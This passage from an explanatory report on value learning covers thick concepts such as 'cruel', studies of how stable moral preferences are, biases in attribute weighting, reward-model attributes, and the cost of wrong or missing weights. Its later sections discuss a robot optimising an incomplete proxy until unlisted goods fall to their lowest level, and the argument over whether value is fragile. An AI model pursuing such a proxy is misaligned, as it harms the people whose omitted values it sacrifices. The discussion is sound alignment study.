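Step 3 draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. He imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 and does so correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and thinks he is going on in the same way. A list of examples doesn't by itself determine what counts as going on in the same way. People agree on how to continue because they find the same things similar, and McDowell thinks that for words like "cruel", which things they find similar depends on what they care about. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if no descriptive pattern unites the things it applies to. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) examines the view that thick concepts are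 irreducibly thick, which would mean that they can't be analyzed into separate parts.

An outsider can predict how people use an evaluative word without agreeing with the evaluation. An atheist historian may be able to predict very well what a medieval monk would call blasphemous. She does this by working out what mattered to the monk, which fits McDowell's argument. Similarly, an AI could learn to use "cruel" correctly without caring about cruelty. If it learned the word from human writing, which is full of people's evaluations, then even classifying every new case as people do wouldn't refute McDowell.

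If McDowell is right, we can't finish identifying the variables before we start on the values. We would have to understand what people care about to know which actions count as cruel.

### An outsider learns "cruel"

Suppose an outsider tries to define "cruel" in purely descriptive terms. The first attempt is "knowingly causing suffering". The second is "causing suffering, knowingly or through indifference, except for the sufferer's own good". The last column of the table gives what most English speakers would probably say.

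| Case | First definition | Second definition | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy torments a cat for fun | Cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| A doctor with no anaesthetic sets a broken bone | Cruel | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| An owner never bothers to check whether a chained dog has water | Not cruel | Cruel | Cruel |
| A judge sends a violent man to prison for a year | Cruel | Cruel | Not cruel |

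The outsider could account for the judge by adding an exception for suffering that protects other people. But many people think it is cruel to torture a prisoner even if the torture protects others. The obvious fix is to make an exception only when the good an action does justifies the suffering, but "justifies" is an evaluative word. McDowell would expect this, because he thinks the outsider can keep adding exceptions and still get new cases wrong until they understand why people object to cruelty.

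Some failures may come from the word rather than the concept. People also call a winter cruel, though it has no motives. A comment on *Wittgenstein's Language Games* points out that words and concepts don't match one to one, so an irregular pattern of use may come from several fairly regular concepts that share a word. This could explain the cruel winter, but it's less convincing for the judge and the torturer, since people seem to apply the same concept to both.

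### Ways to take the concept apart

Simon Blackburn, replying to McDowell, argued that shapelessness is no problem for non-cognitivists. Puns, pratfalls and pompous speeches may have nothing in common except that people find them funny, but we can still distinguish these things from our amusement at them. In the same way, cruel actions might have nothing in common except that people tend to condemn them, and condemnation could still be a reaction to their ordinary descriptive features.

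On Blackburn's view, we can identify the descriptive variables first, but g may be very irregular. Suppose ten yes/no features matter for cruelty, such as whether the victim consented and whether the person enjoyed causing pain. They allow 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of case. If the verdicts follow no pattern, a weighted sum won't reproduce them, and an observer has to learn each one separately. The observer might do better to model the people who give the verdicts and predict their reactions. This is close to what McDowell says the outsider has to do, although Blackburn would explain it differently.

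Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept that someone with no grasp of the evaluation couldn't predict how people use a thick word. They argue that we can still analyse such words into descriptions and thin evaluations like "good". In some cases the description is deliberately incomplete. To call a distribution just is to say that it is good because of some features of how it shares things out, without specifying which features. People who favour equality and people who favour rewarding merit can therefore mean the same thing by "just". In other cases the description itself contains an evaluation. Courage, for example, involves accepting a risk of harm for the sake of goods important enough to justify it.

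We can treat "cruel" like courage. Suppose a villager condemns an action as cruel when it causes an amount of suffering s that exceeds k times the good it does, b:

cruel if s > k × b.

Removing a calf's horns hurts the calf but prevents injuries to other animals later. Say it causes 4 units of suffering and does 3 units of good. A villager with k = 1 calls this cruel, because 4 is more than 3. A villager with k = 2 doesn't, because 4 is less than 2 × 3 = 6. Both think cruelty is bad, and they may give it the same weight, but they will vote differently on a ban. A list that included "no cruelty" would hide their disagreement about what counts as cruel.

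If the good also has to justify the suffering by the villager's own weights, k is the weight on a unit of good divided by the weight on a unit of suffering. If the villager calls actions cruel at 2.2 units of suffering per unit of good, but not at 1.8, an observer can infer that k lies between 1.8 and 2.2. So learning how a person uses a thick word can reveal some of their trade-offs, which learning what they mean by "forest" generally doesn't. Their use of the word doesn't establish the sign, because someone who enjoyed cruelty could draw the line in the same place.

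This seems to be the most useful account for anyone who wants to identify variables first. It replaces "cruel" with suffering and benefit, which are easier to describe without evaluating anything, and moves the trade-off between them into g, where we can ask about it directly. But it requires a suitable analysis of each word, and the formula above is too simple for cruelty because it ignores factors such as the torturer's motives and the prisoner's rights. Adding these may bring in further evaluative terms.

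Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, questions whether the irregularity is special to evaluation. He argues that factors that also affect other kinds of language can explain both shapelessness and the way evaluative words seem to go beyond any description of their uses. "Tall" isn't an evaluative word, but it illustrates how this could work. No single range of heights covers everything that people call tall, because a tall child can be shorter than a short basketball player. An outsider who knew only heights in centimetres would make many mistakes, but could correct them by learning what people were comparing.

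If the same is true of "cruel", the outsider's failures don't show that values are built into the concept. We could still identify the variable first, though L would need to take account of context as well as the action. But context seems less likely to explain the whole disagreement about the calves, since two villagers can stand in the same field, compare the same alternatives and still disagree about whether removing the horns is cruel.

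### A menu of norms

On a contrary view, people's values differ, but this matters little for finding the variables. In a discussion of whether concepts depend on the purposes of whoever forms them, one participant suggested that natural abstractions could supply a menu of possible norms. The shared concepts would limit which norms people can express, and which of those norms to choose would be a separate question. For example, two villagers who both have the concept of a promise can consider the rule "keep your promises", and one may adopt it while the other doesn't.

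Another participant in that discussion expected natural abstractions to work well in general but to fail for morality, because there are infinitely many valid moralities. That isn't a strong objection to the menu, because even three latents can be weighted in infinitely many ways, so a short list of variables is compatible with infinitely many moralities. A bigger problem is that there are so many natural concepts. A menu made from 10,000 of them includes rules about timber volume and the number of owls, along with many rules that nobody has ever wanted, and we need some knowledge of people's values to find the few worth considering.

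The menu also separates concepts from choices more cleanly than thick concepts seem to allow. It could include both "don't cause suffering" and "don't be cruel". People who choose the first may still disagree about how much weight to give it. But even if they also choose "don't be cruel" and give it the same weight, they may disagree about whether to remove the calves' horns, because they may disagree about whether doing so is cruel.

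## When people agree on what matters, do they share stable weights?

An experimenter can avoid the problem of finding the variables by choosing them in advance. Everyone in the study sees the same few facts about each option, and the experimenter works out from their choices how much each fact counts for each person. The results show whether people weigh the facts alike and, if the experimenter repeats the questions, whether each person weighs them the same way both times.

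### Nine attributes and 40 million choices

In the largest study of this kind, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website saw a driverless car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups could differ in nine ways: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were in the car or on the road, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million of these choices.

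For each attribute, Awad and colleagues estimated how much it changed the probability that visitors would spare a group, averaged over everything else. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old, roughly a 75 to 25 split. Age, species and the number of lives had the largest effects. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. When Awad and colleagues divided them in two by any one of these traits, both groups leaned the same way on all nine attributes.

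The strength of the preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their results and found three clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a Southern one, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Noisier answers would shrink all the effects together, so they can't explain why the Southern cluster has one larger effect and one smaller one. People in different countries therefore seem to share the signs of most of these weights but not their sizes.

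The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. We also can't infer much about any one person from the averages. A split of 75 to 25 could mean that everyone favours the young three times out of four, or that three quarters of people always favour the young and the rest always favour the old. And since the website drew most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would give the same answer again.

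### Permission to ignore an attribute

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the forced choice had produced some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the US and UK about one attribute at a time. When people had to say whether cars should save women or men, 87.7% chose women. But when another group could also answer that cars should treat the two equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

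These results are less contradictory than they look, because someone who puts almost no weight on gender still has to pick an answer when gender is the only difference, and even a very slight leaning can decide it. A forced choice like this can reveal the sign of a weight but almost nothing about its size. The Moral Machine has less of this problem because its dilemmas varied several attributes at once, so visitors who wanted to ignore age could choose by another attribute.

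In a reply published with the critique, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not in the one about equal treatment. When Bigman and Gray used less favorable wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

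The reply also reported unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The middle setting meant that the attribute shouldn't matter at all. The preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong, but the preference for high-status people, which had shown up in the dilemmas, disappeared.

The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, so they aren't an independent check. Anchoring on a starting value is a known problem. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) reports an experiment with 320 people in which the starting point an analyst supplied could change how people valued the options.

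### Asking the same person again

A doctor might say on Monday that hospitals should share resources equally, and on Tuesday that they should treat as many patients as possible. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) use this example in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* to explain why a single survey may not show which policy the doctor prefers, if either. To test how often people change their answers, they asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney.

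In the larger of their two experiments, Boerstler and colleagues told participants five things about each patient: the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, how many hours a week they could work afterwards, and how obese they were. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis included the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

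Three of the repeated pairs were easy, with over 99% of answers favouring the same patient, and people almost never changed their answers. On the three controversial pairs, they went against their own usual answer 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. People took longer when they went against their usual answer, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main reason for the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when a weighted sum fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

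A person with perfectly stable weights but noisy choices would behave in much the same way. Under the usual formula for noisy choice, someone picks the patient they prefer 86% of the time when the difference in value is 1.8 times the noise scale, and 99% of the time when it is 4.6 times. So changed answers on close calls aren't evidence that the weights have changed.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often two models would choose the same patient across 5.76 million possible pairs. These are the averages for their linear models:

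| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person, two different sessions | 82.7% |
| Two different people, all sessions | 77.7% |
| A simulated person with a fixed rule, two different sessions | 89.3% |

The simulated person always applies the same rule, so the last row falls short of 100% only because one session's choices don't determine the rule precisely. Agreement was another 6.6 points lower for real people, which is a rough estimate of how much their inconsistency adds to the shortfall. People appear to differ from each other only slightly more than they differ from themselves, but this gap is probably an underestimate. The comparison between people used all of their sessions, and those models would probably agree less often if each were based on just one.

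In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and drinking. They analysed data from 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. They changed them more often when some features favoured one option and others favoured the other.

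The further apart two sessions were, the less the models fitted to them agreed. Constant noise could explain the changed answers, but it does not easily explain this decline, which suggests that some people's weights drifted. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.12.

Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and of their fitted models. The 147 people who were stable on both came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Some of this change must be error in the fitted weights, since each session supplied only 60 choices. The measure of change can only rise over time, because it adds up the differences between consecutive sessions, but its larger rise for these people than for the others is informative.

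### Splitting an attribute

How an analyst writes the list can also affect the weights. Suppose a villager cares about health, the forest and promises, and the analyst replaces "the forest" with "timber, wildlife and places to walk". If those three cover everything the villager values about the forest, their weights should add up to the forest's old weight, because the villager's values haven't changed.

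In experiments, people usually give an objective more total weight when it is split into several attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weigh three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several methods of measuring weights, though the effect was somewhat smaller when the weights came from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an attribute made it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

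*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a more mechanical explanation. People start by dividing the weight equally among the items in front of them, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. To see how large the effect could be, suppose the villager's real weights are 50% for health, 30% for the forest and 20% for promises, and they always stop halfway between equal weights and the real ones.

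| | Real weight | Stated, with three items | Stated, with the forest split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 50% | 41.7% | 35% |
| Forest | 30% | 31.7% | 45% |
| Promises | 20% | 26.7% | 20% |

With five items, the villager starts at 20% for each. Each part of the forest has a real weight of 10%, so it ends up at 15%, and together the parts outweigh health. If the analyst had first asked for the weights of the three main headings and then divided the forest's share among its parts, the forest would have stayed at 31.7%.

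An analyst who knew how far the villager adjusted could work backwards to the real weights, and the same paper proposes a correction of this kind. But the correction assumes that the villager has real weights, which the splitting experiments don't establish.

*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change which attributes come out as most important. The paper's explanation is that people's answers mainly reflect the order of importance, and only partly reflect how much more important one attribute is than another. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, add that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and can't show that any particular person has a bias. This limits what the averages tell us about the size of the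 effect for individuals, but the list still isn't neutral. Even with a fixed list, the weights depend on how people are asked. The thesis *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* compared five standard methods based on the same theory and found that they gave different weights, because people limited their answers to the numbers each method seemed to suggest.

### Changing the range

When a decision affects only a tenth of the forest, the forest's weight should shrink in proportion, but people adjust their weights much less. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collected the evidence using an index that is 1 if people adjust their weights correctly and 0 if they don't adjust at all. The index averaged 0.34 in each of two sets of experiments. In another set, five of six experiments found no adjustment. In Monat's example, a car buyer puts 70%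 of the weight on price, but the three cars on offer differ by only $200, so that weight should fall to about 18%. With an index of 0.62, which is better than most people manage, it falls to only 51%.

The method of asking makes a big difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* compared three methods. According to Monat's summary, the index was 0.12 when people rated how important each attribute was, 0.62 when they compared the effects of moving each attribute from its worst value to its best, and 0.63–0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. So trade-off questions get closer to what the theory requires, though people find them harder.

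In one sense, these weights are too stable. Suppose the villager says "health 60, forest 40" whether the decision affects the whole forest or a tenth of it. In the first case, the whole forest is worth two thirds as much as health. In the second, a tenth of the forest is worth that much, so the whole forest would be worth nearly seven times as much as health. The same weights therefore imply trade-offs that differ by a factor of ten.

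People who say that health matters more than the forest may be expressing a general attitude, or they may have a typical range in mind and ignore the one in the question. Monat takes a similar view and recommends letting people keep their general weights while scoring the options on a scale from the worst to the best they can imagine. That seems sensible if people have such a range in mind, but *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested weights based on people's intuitive ranges and found them no better than weights based on the ranges the experimenters supplied.

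### Attributes in reward models

Developers of language models face a similar task. They often train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like each answer. Some reward models score an answer on several named attributes and then combine the scores. In 2024, people rated answers for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from the same year, weights its attributes differently depending on the user's request.

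PrefPalette, a system from 2025, learned how 45 Reddit communities weigh a common set of attributes. Scholarly communities favoured longer and more stimulating comments, argumentative ones favoured sarcasm and directness, and support groups favoured empathy. As with the Moral Machine, one list of attributes worked for every group, but the weights had to be learned separately for each. These weights describe which comments a community rewards, which may not be the ones its members would endorse.

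In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learns a set of features from many people's choices, then represents each person by their own weights on those features. It can adapt to a new person quickly because it only has to learn that person's weights. Here, finding the variables first makes finding the weights much easier in practice, but the model still needs preference data to find the variables.

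Even a named attribute may have a weight that the data can't determine. Suppose every answer people have rated scores the same on helpfulness as on correctness. A reward model with weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.2 on correctness then makes the same predictions for these answers as one with weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The people who gave the ratings may well have a definite view about which matters more. To find out, we would need to show them answers that are helpful but wrong, or correct but useless.

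Unstable answers also make prediction harder. Keswani and colleagues trained a preference model on each participant's choices between kidney patients, using a method related to one developers use for language models. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. This doesn't show that the model had the wrong weights, because noisy choices are hard to predict even with the right ones. More tellingly, when they trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its predictions for the unstable group got worse over time in three cases out of four. They also trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, on everyone's choices together, and it did worse than the individual models for every group.

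### Noise around a true weight

The simplest interpretation is that each person has exact weights and expresses them imperfectly. This explains much of what the kidney studies found, since people waver mostly on close decisions. An investigator could average out the noise by repeating the questions.

By contrast, the effects of splitting, range and wording don't average out. In the invented example, if an analyst asks a thousand times, the average will settle on 45% for the split forest and 31.7% for the whole forest. Someone who believes in a true weight has to say which question measures it best. Trade-off questions are a reasonable choice, since people's answers to them respond more to what is at stake. That makes the answers more consistent with the theory, but not necessarily true.

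### Preferences built during questioning

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than reporting one they already had. In a famous 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning, while asking for a price draws attention to the prize, and people seem to base their answer on whatever they are attending to.

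Awad and colleagues allow for something like this in their reply to Bigman and Gray. The dilemmas and the direct questions may both measure one stable set of preferences, or they may bring out different parts of preferences that are fragmented and not yet settled.

If preferences do solidify with practice, an investigator should trust later answers more. But the people in the kidney study who gradually relied on fewer features might have been either working out what they thought or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that we would want to use the later answers in the first case and ignore them in the second, and that we can't tell the two apart from choices alone. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

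New circumstances can also require people to settle something their old preferences left open. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that landowners controlled the space above their land without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A landowner in 1850 might sincerely have wanted control all the way up, but it would be odd to say they already had an exact weight on it compared with cheap flights. Sotala concludes that a utility function is a poor model of human values because it leaves out the reasons for a preference and how the preference might change. One could reply that the utility function was always about deeper things, such as privacy and quiet, and only the means of getting them changed. That reply assumes the weights on those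 deeper things were already settled, which is open to the same question.

### Options on a par

People may also find that no exact weight is right, however long they reflect. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

Her argument starts with a test other philosophers had also used. Suppose the villager can't say that a village with healthy neighbours is better or worse than one with a forest and kept promises. We add a small improvement to the first village, such as a new bench. If the two villages had been exactly equal, the bench would make the first better than the second. But the villager may still not think it is better, which suggests that the two weren't equal.

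Some philosophers conclude that such options can't be compared at all. Chang disagrees, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so musicians and sculptors can be compared. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, that ends with Michelangelo. It seems implausible that one small improvement would make comparison impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. If neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative, there must be a fourth relation between them. Critics reply that "more creative than" could be vague, in which case there needn't be a fourth relation or a sharp point where comparison fails.

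The bench test doesn't rule out an exact weight that the villager can't detect. Suppose the two villages are otherwise equal, the bench is worth 0.1, and the noise scale is 2. The bench then raises the chance of choosing the first village from 50% to about 51%, and we would need over 6,000 repeated choices to notice the difference reliably. The kidney studies don't help much either, because participants had to choose a patient even if they thought neither had the better claim.

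Economists have a way to represent preferences with gaps like this. They replace the single utility function with a set of them, and count one option as better only if every function in the set agrees. Suppose the villager's weight on promises is 1, and any split of the remaining 8 between health and the forest is acceptable as long as health gets between 4 and 5. Health alone beats the forest with kept promises if its weight is above 4.5, so the set disagrees about these two villages. It still disagrees if we add a bench worth 0.1 to the first. (This representation leaves open whether the two are on a par or can't be compared.)

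An investigator might report "between 4 and 5" for two villagers and mean different things. One villager may have a weight of exactly 4.7 that the investigator hasn't yet pinned down, or that the available choices can never reveal, like the weights on helpfulness and correctness when the two always go together. The right new question might still reveal it. The other villager may have no exact weight. The interval is then a complete description, and more questions won't narrow it, because the villager could reasonably answer them either way. Chang thinks that people facing such a choice can commit themselves to one of the options and so help to determine what they value. If she is right, a helper who picks a number from the interval on the villager's behalf has made a decision that belonged to the villager, rather than a measurement error.

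## How much is lost when the variables are right and the weights are wrong?

Wrong weights sometimes cause no loss. Suppose a villager gives health a weight of 5, the forest 3 and promises 1, and a helper can provide all three goods at once. The helper will choose the best outcome with any positive weights. A helper who leaves promises off the list won't care whether people keep them, and so may lose 1 of the 9 available points. A helper who thinks kept promises are bad will lose that point.

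Weights matter when getting more of one good means getting less of another. As an illustration that doesn't come from the works discussed, suppose the villager's utility is 0.5 times the level of health plus 0.5 times the level of the forest, and both levels are now 1. Felling the forest would reduce its level to 0. In one case, selling the timber would raise health to 1.01. In another, felling would be so expensive that health would drop to 0.8.

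| Helper's weight on the forest | Felling raises health slightly | Felling lowers health |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 0.1 (too low) | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 0 (missing) | Fells it | Keeps it |
| −0.5 (wrong sign) | Fells it | Fells it |

The helper whose weight on the forest is too low would fell it for a health gain of more than 0.2, whereas the villager would want a gain of more than 1. The helper who has left the forest out would fell it for any gain in health, and the one with the wrong sign would give up some health to get rid of it. A helper who doesn't know how rational the villager is can't rule out having every sign wrong, in which case better optimisation brings the result closer to the worst possible outcome.

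### Splitting a budget

Now suppose the helper has a budget of 1 and spends x1 on health and x2 on the forest. Each good has diminishing returns, and the villager's utility is

u = w1 log x1 + w2 log x2,

where the logarithms are natural and the weights add up to 1. At the best split, a little extra money does equal good in both places, so w1/x1 = w2/x2. The helper should therefore spend a share of the budget on each good equal to its weight. A helper who believes the weights are v1 and v2 will spend v1 and v2 instead, and the villager loses

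w1 log(w1/v1) + w2 log(w2/v2).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of v from w. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the helper assumes 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.22, which is as bad as throwing away 20% of the budget and splitting the rest correctly. The table gives the loss for other assumed weights when the true weights are equal.

| Assumed weights | Loss of utility | Equivalent share of the budget |
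|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.61 | 80% |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 1 and 0 | Unlimited | 100% |

Small errors in the weights cause very little loss. The error in the second row is six times as large as the one in the first, but the loss is about 44 times as large. As an assumed weight approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, and a weight of zero is equivalent to leaving the variable out.

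Disagreements about weights also matter less when a budget can be divided. The villager with weights of 5, 3 and 1 and the villager with weights of 4, 3 and 2 made opposite choices between health alone and the forest with kept promises. If they could divide a budget among all three goods, using the other's weights would be only about as bad for either of them as losing 5% of the budget.

The loss in the last row is unlimited because utility is logarithmic, which makes having none of a good infinitely bad. If utility grew with the square root of each good instead, leaving out one of two equally important goods would be as bad as losing half the budget.

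### Steady returns and the wrong shape

If returns don't diminish, utility is w1x1 + w2x2, and the helper spends everything on the good with the larger assumed weight. Suppose the true weights are 0.9 on health and 0.1 on the forest, but the helper assumes 0.45 and 0.55. The whole budget goes to the forest, and the villager gets a utility of 0.1 instead of the possible 0.9. With logarithmic returns, the same mistake would have been as bad for the villager as losing 36% of the budget.

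Yet assuming weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have caused no loss, because the helper would still have spent everything on health. If those had been the true weights and the helper had swapped them, it would have spent all the money on the wrong good for a loss of only 0.02. So a small error can completely change what a helper does without doing much harm.

*On the fragility of values* makes a more general argument for this kind of robustness. Suppose U is the correct utility function, but the helper maximises U + W, where W is an error that always lies between 0 and 1. Because W can add at most 1 to a worse outcome's score, the outcome the helper chooses is at most 1 unit worse than the best outcome according to U. If 1 unit is small on the scale of U, the outcome is still good. The essay concludes that values are fairly robust once they are fully spelled out, and that the fragile part is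 defining them.

By this argument, the loss depends on how much the error in utility can vary across the outcomes the helper can reach. An error of 0.01 in the forest's weight can cause a loss of at most 0.01 if the forest's level runs from 0 to 1, but a loss of up to 10 if a more powerful helper can push that level from 0 to 1,000. With logarithmic returns, the resulting error in utility has no limit, because log x falls without bound as x approaches zero.

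The helper may also get the shape of the evaluation function wrong. Suppose the villager has logarithmic returns, with weights of 0.6 on health and 0.4 on the forest. A helper who knows both variables and both weights but thinks returns are constant will spend everything on health. The villager ends up with no forest, which is as bad as if the helper had left out that variable.

### Leaving attributes off the list

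In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about missing variables. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person can describe only some of these attributes to a robot. The robot then pursues a proxy, which can be any continuous function that rises with each described attribute.

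If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every attribute not on the list ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute on the list.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which leaving attributes out of the proxy is disastrous. If some unlisted attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually bring the person down to any given level of utility or below, however low that level is and whichever proxy they chose. The theorem also requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. They prove that without this condition, the guarantee of disaster fails for some proxies.

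Diminishing returns often satisfy the condition, but steady returns don't. If a villager's utility is 0.9 times health plus 0.1 times the forest, and each unit taken from the forest adds a unit of health, the villager gains 0.8 from every such trade. A robot that maximized only health would keep making the villager better off, even if the forest's level could fall without limit.

How far attributes can fall matters just as much. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement.

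If no attribute can go below zero and the system maximises the sum of the two listed attributes, it sets each of them to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. The total is then 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20. A site that started with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others would have scored 16, so the optimisation has made things worse, but not disastrously. The loss could be unlimited only if well-being could keep falling and each further fall freed resources for the listed attributes.

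### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky made a much broader claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, and that losing a single component of those values could be enough to produce such a future.

Yudkowsky gives three examples of leaving out a value. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued human feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, might enjoy the sense of having made a discovery without ever discovering anything. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

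Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that these examples all set some component to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learns from a lot of data seems more likely to get many things slightly wrong, such as valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

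She also points out that people's values would probably differ even after a lot of reflection. If an AI's values fell within the range of human values, the future it produced might be no worse, from your point of view, than one that other people controlled. She allows that this could still be a great loss compared with a future that followed your own values exactly. She says nobody knows how close the AI's values would have to be.

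The budget example mostly supports Grace on weights. With logarithmic returns, the helper had to get a weight badly wrong before the loss became serious. The examples also support Yudkowsky on omissions, at least where having none of something is terrible. But one can also read his boredom example as an error in the shape of the utility function. A mind could value good experiences as much as we do but think the millionth repetition is worth as much as the first. It would have the right variable and a reasonable weight, but would still fill the future with one repeated experience.

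Grace's argument also relies on training data to keep the errors small. This seems reasonable for things that vary a lot in the data, as faces do. It's less convincing when the data don't determine a weight, for example because every answer a reward model learns from is exactly as helpful as it is correct.

The comparison with faces is also weak because a face generator produces typical faces rather than searching for the image that best fits its learned model of a face. When people search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get strange patterns. A powerful system that pursued learned values would be doing something more like that search. How much this matters depends on how hard the system optimises and on whether people can correct it along the way.

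### Averaging over what remains possible

Often we can only narrow a person's evaluation function down to several candidates. If we can say how likely each candidate is, we can choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities. With the logarithmic budget, this means splitting the money in proportion to the average weights.

Suppose the weights on health and the forest are equally likely to be 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. A helper who averages the two pairs splits the budget evenly and loses the equivalent of 31% of it, whichever pair is right. A helper who acts on one pair loses nothing if it is right and 83% if it is wrong.

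Averaging also gives some protection against leaving a variable out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the forest has a weight of 0.5 and a 90% chance that it has none. The average weight is 0.05, so the helper spends 5% of the budget on the forest. If the forest turns out not to matter, that 5% is wasted. If it does matter, the loss is equivalent to 56% of the budget, which is still much better than having no forest at all. This only works if the helper considered that the villager might care about the forest.

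The average also depends on how we scale the candidates. Suppose returns are steady and two candidates are equally likely, one with weights of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on the forest, and the other with 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, so the helper spends everything on health. If we double the second candidate's weights to 0.4 and 1.6, it still implies the same choices, but the averages become 0.65 and 0.85, and the helper spends everything on the forest. Averaging therefore works when we have sensible probabilities and a reason to choose a particular common scale, and a person's choices alone may not give us either.

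### Guarding against the worst case

Without probabilities for the candidate functions, we can choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose doing this across all the reward functions that fit the feedback. They reject the usual practice of picking any one of these functions and treating it as the true one, because the result may be very bad under the true function, with no warning. They don't average over the set because they assume only that it contains the true function.

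Their approach also gives the worst-case loss under the best available choice. If that loss is too large, we need more feedback or have to accept a weaker guarantee. The safest compromise may even be a reward function that the feedback has already ruled out. For example, if the helper knows that one weight is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, but not which is which, an even split makes sense even though the true weights can't be equal.

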